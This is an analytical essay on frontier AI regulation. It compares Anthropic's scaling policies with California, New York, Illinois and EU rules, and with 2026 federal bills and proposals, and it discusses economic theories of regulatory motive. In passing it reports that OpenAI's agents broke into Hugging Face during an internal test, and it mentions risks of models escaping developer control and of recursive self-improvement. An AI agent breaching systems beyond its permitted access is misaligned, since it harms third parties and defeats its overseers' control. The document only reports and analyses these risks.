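| **Release report** | System card by choice | Public system card | Public summary of risk assessments | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form | Report to the regulator before release |
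| **Incident report** | No promise to report to a government | Not in the core tenets | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cyber breach |
| **Outside audit** | Roughly yearly outside review of procedures | Not in the core tenets | None | None | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
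| **Penalty** | None | Illegal to lie about compliance | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m, then $3m | Up to $1m, then $3m | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
| **Blocking power** | Only Anthropic's promise to stop itself | None | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | Under the AI Act, the Commission can order recalls |

The entries on blocking power for New York and Illinois need a qualification. Both states bar large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement that lists their owners, addresses and contacts. But the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and neither state can refuse a statement because it thinks the model is dangerous.

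### How a voluntary threshold became a legal duty

The RSP's CBRN-3 threshold was for models that could help people with basic technical training get CBRN weapons. Before SB 53, the threshold was voluntary, so Anthropic could have deleted it, or kept it and ignored a test result, without breaking any rule specific to AI.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. Together, these requirements describe the basic if-then structure of the RSP, but the law does not set any thresholds or safeguards itself.

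Other clauses give the company's text legal force. Suppose a developer's framework contains a threshold like CBRN-3 and a promise to release a model that crosses it only after outside experts have failed to get past the model's safeguards. The company's tests show that a new model has crossed the threshold. If the company releases the model without bringing in the experts, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue. If it announces that the model stayed below the threshold, it has probably also made a materially false statement, unless it said so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The company must also publish a summary of the test results by the day of release.

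Suppose the company foresees the problem and rewrites the threshold to cover only models that could help a trained virologist do something new, so the model no longer crosses the threshold. SB 53 allows this. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within thirty days of the change, but it does not need the state's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The company could release the model before the thirty days are up, although the release report would have to summarise its risk assessments.

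A company in California can therefore still decide where to set its thresholds, which tests to run, which safeguards to apply and whether anything would make it stop. It may not need capability thresholds at all, since the clause refers to thresholds the developer uses and does not plainly require it to have any. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none in METR's comparison. The attorney general might read the clause more strictly.

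This protection is narrower than some of Anthropic's language suggests. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later, but the law still lets them do so openly.

The protection also depends on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the RSP in February 2026. Even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and the reasons for the change.

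### Where the laws go further, and where they fall short

All three state laws contain the core of the July proposal: a public framework, a public report with each new model and a ban on lying about compliance. They go beyond that core by requiring companies to report incidents and to tell the state about the risks of models they use internally. The California and Illinois laws themselves forbid retaliation against safety employees, while Anthropic's July text relied on existing protections. Illinois also replaces self-certification with an outside auditor, probably the most important addition because the auditor has access to the unredacted evidence.

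The state laws are weaker than the proposal in one respect. A developer that spent $2 billion a year on research but had revenue of only $50 million, because it had barely begun selling anything, would exceed Anthropic's example threshold for spending. Under the state laws, it would not count as a large developer and would not need a framework, however powerful its models were. It would still have some duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about new models.

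The gap between the state laws and the RSP of 2025 is much larger. None of the three states requires the RSP's schedule of tests, its specified safeguards or its promise to hold back a model that lacked them. A competitor could comply with a much weaker framework, as it could have under Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047.

The European code is the closest to the RSP in substance. It requires periodic tests during development, safeguards for each tier of risk and another assessment if the risk is unacceptable. The company still chooses the criteria, but it must justify them to a regulator that can see the full text and order a recall. The code is much closer to the compulsory testing Amodei requested in 2023 than to the disclosure Anthropic requested in 2025.

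### Why similar wording does not prove Anthropic was the source

Judging by the dates, these laws probably did not originate with the July proposal. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amendment left its core transparency requirements largely intact. The European code appeared three days after Anthropic's proposal, but its drafters had been working on it for nine months. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would also have required a safety protocol. The RSP is older than all of these, so it could have influenced them even if the July text did not.

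SB 53 also had possible sources other than Anthropic. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law's findings cite the governor's working group and state that "the major artificial intelligence developers" had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. That statement is good evidence that legislators had the companies' frameworks in mind, but it doesn't name any company.

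New York and Illinois drew on California's SB 53, so the three state laws are not three separate signs of Anthropic's influence. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of New York's text with California's. The finding about industry best practice appears in both laws in almost the same words. Illinois then based its law on the other two, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Both states could copy California's wording without anyone at Anthropic being involved.

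Shared distinctive vocabulary would be better evidence that the laws drew on Anthropic's proposal, but there is little of it. None of the three state laws uses Anthropic's name for its proposed document, "Secure Development Framework", or mentions its AI Safety Levels. All three use the term "frontier AI framework". Legislators may still have taken the idea and changed the name, but by 2025 they could have found the same idea in the published policies of a dozen companies.

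## What did developers ask for in 2026, and why did the requests grow stronger?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 partly because it feared that developers would cut back their safety programmes to keep up with each other. In February 2026, it gave up one of its main promises for much the same reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep its models' risks acceptably low. By the end of the year, its chief executive was asking Congress to let the government stop any company, including Anthropic, from training a model whose safeguards had fallen behind.

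### The promises Anthropic would no longer make alone

Version 3.0 divides safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic recommends the measures on the second list but does not promise to take them, though some used to be its own commitments.

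Anthropic recommends that the developer of any model that could compress two years of AI progress into one make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a powerful state, could steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, thorough logs of its own AI development and public reports on the results. It may well meet the standard it recommends, but it has not promised to do so before training such a model.

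Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. Suppose two companies are about to train models that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and only one stops to build protections. The world still faces the other company's model, and the company that stopped has fallen behind, so it has less chance to do safety research on the best models and less influence over the industry. If both had stopped, everyone would have been safer. Anthropic concluded that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

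A pause by one developer is probably more useful than the argument implies, because it leaves criminals one fewer dangerous model to steal or misuse. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, add that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to solve the collective problem.

Still, the old promise had an exception. From its second version, the RSP let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund largely accept the collective action argument and prefer an open retreat to a promise that nobody would keep.

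In their most important reply, Williams and Freund argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should lobby harder for rules that make every company careful. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less about this than its own reasoning required, though they recognised that the politics were difficult.

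This criticism rests on a point Anthropic had made itself. It wrote in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. No state law works like this. Even under Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported early in 2026, auditors check only whether companies comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still separates company plans from industry recommendations.

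### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic's requests began to match its argument more closely in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company now wanted more than transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. Amodei now thought that evidence was available. According to Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

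Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory technical testing and government power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

This history leaves out Amodei's testimony of July 2023, in which he had already compared AI models to aeroplanes and asked for compulsory tests. The June proposal returned to that request after about two years in which Anthropic had asked for less. Amodei also gave a political reason for asking for less, which fits the testimony better. He wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

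Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, and the spending test would close the gap those laws leave for companies with hardly any sales.

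The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic had added risk reports to its own policy only that February, so it was again asking for a law that would require all developers to do something it already did.

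Anthropic's proposal is stricter than the state laws in some details and looser in others. It would count any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, while the California law counts a theft only if someone dies or is injured. But it would give developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

The first large addition is outside testing. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start regularly engaging an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's own policy requires less outside review. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 makes it compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic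 has significantly redacted the risk report.

Anthropic foresaw that developers would look for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random.

### How the power to block a model would work

The other large addition is blocking power, which Anthropic presented as a set of options. In the main one, a government agency could act on four grounds:

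- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

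Suppose a developer gives an evaluator only two days with a new model, and the evaluator says publicly that this was far too little time. The agency could seek to stop the developer from deploying further models until the evaluator had properly evaluated the new one. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

Under one optional safeguard, which Anthropic called "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If the evaluator were satisfied but the agency's own scientists were not, the agency could do nothing. Another optional safeguard would make the agency go to court for every remedy, though it might get temporary powers if a catastrophe were imminent. Anthropic said that governments could mix these options and start with a lighter version, so its request ranges from a regulator close to the FAA to a much weaker one.

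The framework was firmer about preemption. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted the federal law to displace only state rules on the functions it covered, such as testing for catastrophic risk. It also said that complying with the federal law should not shield a company from liability under other state laws.

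### How close were OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind set out their own proposals at about the same time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three proposals. All three developers wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and wanted the United States to lead.

Hassabis and Altman disagreed about who should have final authority. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would begin with voluntary reviews before release and might later make them a condition of entering the market. Altman proposed an American-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

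An American legislature could turn Amodei's proposal into a power to block a model more directly than it could Hassabis's, which would need a second decision to become compulsory, or Altman's, which would need agreement between countries. Axios describes the agency Amodei proposed as able to block a release immediately. This fits his comparison with the FAA, but Anthropic's framework also offered governments the option of making the agency go to court.

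Even a voluntary body was a change for Google, which in 2023 had preferred existing regulators to a new one. OpenAI's position changed again on 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The change was partial, because OpenAI had already argued for federal rules when it opposed SB 1047, though no federal law was close to passing then. By September 2026, Congress had several bills before it, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

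### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October, Politico reported on a confidential bill it had obtained, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a judge for an order blocking a model, according to the Baker Botts summary.

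Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, which is partly true. The bill's court enforcement and outside evaluation come from the framework. The framework also let developers engage their own evaluators, but it suggested pooled or government funding to keep the evaluators independent.

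But the October draft, as Politico described it, made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all. In the June proposal, an imminent catastrophe was only a reason to give the agency temporary powers before a court had ruled, or to speed up the lawsuit. The developer that gave its evaluator only two days could have faced a ban on further deployments under the June proposal, but under the draft the government could not block its model on that ground alone.

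The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from state law. California uses them to define the risks that a company's framework must address, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to define how bad things must look before the government can step in.

If a model could guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen and its safeguards were easy to defeat, someone might well misuse it within a year or two. But if nobody could point to a person preparing an attack, a judge could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent.

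### Was the draft too weak?

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. He argued that it might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. He also feared that passing it would forestall stronger regulation later, at a time when Congress seemed unusually willing to act. Simeon Campos had made the same objection to weak scaling policies in 2023.

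The original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft shared a weakness, since both used the word "imminent". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The main difference is that the secretary could act directly and could stop development as well as release, while Anthropic's draft required the government to go to a judge and covered release and use.

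Hashim's claim about existing powers is plausible because, Axios reports, the Trump administration had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A law that set narrow conditions for blocking a model could make such improvised action harder. Anthropic could reply that this limit would be good, since a government that can stop any model at will can also punish companies it dislikes. The June framework would have barred the agency from treating a developer worse for reasons unrelated to its models' risks.

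Many safety groups had already said what they would accept. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, make independent audits compulsory, and let states go further than federal law. Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, also signed. Anthropic's draft included independent evaluations but would have overridden some state laws. Even the June framework left developers to describe their own standards for assessing risk, and evaluators to criticise those standards.

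The draft also went well beyond what the Trump administration wanted. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government access to new models but explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September, Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation, saying strong rules could drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

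### What would a federal law replace?

Preemption makes a bill's strength harder to judge, because a modest federal law could leave the public worse protected if it overrode better state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released FRONTIER's predecessor, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

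*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considered it net-negative as written because it preempted so many state laws. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's October draft, as does the test Anthropic set in June. A bill that limited blocking to imminent catastrophes would have been weaker than the strongest options in the framework, so by that test it should not have overridden state laws on frontier safety.

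Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they turned the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July, with four other sponsors from both parties. The bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models. FAI, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it generally preserved state authority over how people deploy and use AI.

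Some companies wanted more preemption than this. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for a single national standard and estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

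On November 19, however, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones alone. By then, Democrats working on AI generally wanted federal law to set only a minimum. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting a testing and auditing bill on the same basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

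### From blocking releases to slowing research

On 12 September, a month before the draft bill leaked, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. None of Anthropic's earlier proposals had included such a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN.

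The draft bill is a poor match for the essay, because a power to block models that are about to cause a catastrophe does little to slow research inside a company. Anthropic said it had been advocating the bill's proposals since June, so the draft may reflect its thinking before the summer's incidents.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed principles for a law that would directly address the pace of frontier AI development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest outline. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government bodies or authorised third parties would carry out compulsory tests and audits, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could block training, internal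 use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, or if it reached a given level of ability without the safety and security measures required for that level.

This last power closely resembles the pause Anthropic promised in its first RSP. Nine months after Anthropic dropped that promise, Amodei wanted the government to be able to impose such a pause on every frontier developer. The legislation he asked for was now closer to the original RSP than ever before.

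Amodei again wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Amodei welcomed voluntary efforts such as September's White House accord, but argued that a single company backing out could endanger the public.

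### Sixty to ninety days in law, fourteen in practice

The most original proposal would require a developer that had trained a much more capable frontier model to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. The delay would give researchers time to study a new model before it was used to improve the next one.

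Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. If it finished training a model on 1 March, it could use the model in research on the model's successor from 15 March. If the legal wait also began when training ended, the same research could not start until a date between 30 April and 30 May. During the 14 days, Anthropic will still use the model for safety and security research if it has checked that internal use is safe.

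The legal wait is thus about four to six times longer than the voluntary one, as one would expect from the collective action argument made in February. If Anthropic alone waits 90 days, its competitors gain up to three months to use their newest models for research, but if every company the law covers waits that long, none of them gains on the others. Amodei paired the proposal with tighter controls on chip exports to China, partly because a larger American lead would give companies more room to be careful.

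But the gap also means that, unless Congress acts, Anthropic is making only a fraction of the sacrifice it says safety requires. Amodei called the trial a first step towards a speed limit. The trial's value will depend on what Anthropic's researchers can learn about a model in two weeks, and on whether they would extend the wait if they found something worrying.

Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice. To improve security and alignment, it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, and the company said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The delay suggests that Anthropic sees some value in short delays even when it acts alone, but wants a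 law for long ones.

Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that Amodei offered his principles as a minimum, but criticized Anthropic's wider strategy. He argued that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build the most capable models itself, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate" for what the companies are racing towards.

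### The bills that went further

Lawmakers had meanwhile written bills at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposed by 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican.

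| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Independent bodies that Commerce licenses | The commerce secretary could act on an "imminent catastrophic risk" | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |
| **Anthropic's draft, October** | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | With a court order, for an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Overrides some |
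| **Amodei's principles, November** | Government bodies or authorised third parties | For unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | States could go further in most areas |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Independent verification organisations | If the model is dangerous | Keeps stronger state laws |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | No release without prior approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
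| **SAFE AI Act, draft** | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger state laws |

MONITOR would create a licensing system, much as Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would have the government set safety standards and test models before a company used them internally or released them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

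Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest proposal, mainly because it is the first to deal with the pace of development. SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Department of Commerce, make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. The Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, whereas Amodei's waiting period would only delay the use of each new model. SAFE's largest weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If developers released a new generation of models every six months, three generations would appear before the main rules applied.

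Two narrower bills differ in what happens when the regulator falls behind. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model before deployment, and could take another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Under MONITOR, the developer would need approval, so an overworked regulator would delay deployment.

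Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. Amodei's November principles explicitly cover internal use.

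### Why did the requests grow?

Amodei's explanation, that the evidence of danger had become much stronger, fits the dates fairly well. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and published the Advanced AI Framework in June. Bullock, who had no need to defend Anthropic, also observed a remarkable change in the policy debate after April, including among officials who had previously dismissed national security risks from AI. But Anthropic had argued for binding its competitors in February, before Mythos, so it already had its own reason to want a strong law. The new evidence may have made it easier to ask for one.

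Anthropic's earlier requests had also become law in some states. In July 2025, no American law in force required developers to publish a safety framework. A year later, three states had enacted that requirement, so asking for it again would have added little, except in Congress.

By November, officials were ahead of Anthropic on some points. On the 18th, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, published recommendations for California that included state safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, and emergency shutdown orders. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they also included a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The next day, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of their legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan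 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Amodei published his proposal for a waiting period twelve days after Newsom's recommendations. He had called for a slowdown in September, so he did not simply follow California, but he should not be credited with introducing officials to the idea of limiting self-improvement.

The elections on 3 November made a strong federal law more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, discussed Amodei's second essay in the context of this change, which takes effect in January. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a bill that Trump opposes would also need many Republican votes.

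## Why would a leading company want its rivals bound by its own rules?

Anthropic says it wants laws because a developer that is careful alone would fall behind its rivals. Its critics say it wants them because strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. Companies in other industries asked for regulation long before AI developers did, and the economists and political scientists who studied them suggest several other motives. Most of these motives lead to the same public request, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive. The details are better evidence, and Anthropic's record on them is better than its critics acknowledge, especially on legal liability, though some of its requests would have burdened it very little.

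### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, two developers each earn 10. Safeguards cost 2, and a developer that adopts them alone also loses 3 to its rival, perhaps because its models come out later. Each developer that adopts safeguards makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth 1.5 to each company.

| | Rival adopts safeguards | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader adopts safeguards** | 11 each | Leader 6.5, rival 14.5 |
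| **Leader does not** | Leader 14.5, rival 6.5 | 10 each |

If the leader and its rival both adopt safeguards, each pays 2 and gains 3 from the lower risk, so it goes from 10 to 11. If only the leader adopts them, it pays 2, loses 3 in business and gains 1.5 from the lower risk, which leaves it with 6.5. Each company earns more by not adopting safeguards, whatever the other does, so both stay at 10 although both would prefer 11. A law that makes both adopt safeguards solves the problem, and Anthropic made essentially this argument in February 2026.

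Now suppose lower risk is worth nothing to either company. If both adopt safeguards, each earns 8, so two companies with no prior commitments would not want a rule. But a leader that has already promised safeguards to its customers and staff, and can't easily drop them, earns only 5 if its rival doesn't adopt them. A rule would raise that to 8, so this leader wants one even though it places no value on lower risk.

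The rival's opposition doesn't show that the rule is a commercial trick, because the rival would prefer no rule whether or not lower risk is valuable. If the leader is committed to its safeguards, a rule cuts the rival's payoff from 14.5 to 11 when lower risk is valuable, and from 13 to 8 when it is worthless.

Anthropic became less like the committed leader in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. A company that can abandon a costly safeguard has less need for a law to stop rivals from gaining an advantage by going without it. Yet Anthropic's requests to governments became stronger over the following months. This is some evidence against the purely commercial version of the example, but it is limited because Anthropic kept many other safeguards that cost it money.

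### Commercial motives for wanting a rule

In the example, the rule costs both companies the same. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, studied companies that gain by raising their competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1987) argued that this strategy is more credible than predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive a competitor out, and that it can work even if the competitor stays in business. A competitor with higher costs will tend to sell less and charge more, so the company that raised those costs can profit immediately.

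Suppose instead that neither company in the example cares about safety or has any safeguards. A rule requiring them costs the leader 1, because it already has most of the staff it needs, and costs the rival 4. The rival raises its prices, and business worth 2 moves to the leader. The leader ends up with 11 and the rival with 4, so the leader would lobby for safeguards that it would never have adopted voluntarily.

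*Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, says the early theory focused on costs that rise with a company's output. But much of the cost of a safety framework is fixed, since a safety team or an audit costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. A uniform duty therefore burdens small developers more, unless the law exempts them.

George Stigler argued more broadly in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and use it to keep out new companies or hold back substitutes for their products. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine. For a company that sells access to its AI models, a comparable substitute would be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stigler's article is the classic source for the idea of regulatory capture, in which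 regulation serves the regulated companies at the public's expense.

Moral and commercial interests can also support the same rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) gives the example of the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported it because it gave them the Sunday trade. The Baptists also gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. A single AI company could have both motives, with staff who sincerely fear a catastrophe and investors who would profit from the rules. If so, Anthropic's fears could be sincere even if it gains from a law.

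In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described companies that want a strict rule extended because they already have to obey it somewhere. German carmakers, for example, already met strict American emissions standards for the cars they exported, which gave them a reason to accept similar standards in Europe. OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026 partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* said that the bill closely mirrored the frameworks in California and New York and would advance a consistent national one. OpenAI was already subject to California's law, so a similar duty in Illinois would add little to its obligations. But SB 315 also required independent audits, which California did not.

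A company may also support a mild law to avoid a stricter one. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies sometimes cut pollution voluntarily for a similar reason, by just enough that campaigners no longer find a stricter law worth fighting for. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals do not fit this motive well because, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, they went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The October draft bill fits it better, since the stronger FRONTIER Act was already before Congress.

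### The accusation of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied to an X post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, understood the charge to be mainly that talk of AI safety was just a commercial tactic.

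Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

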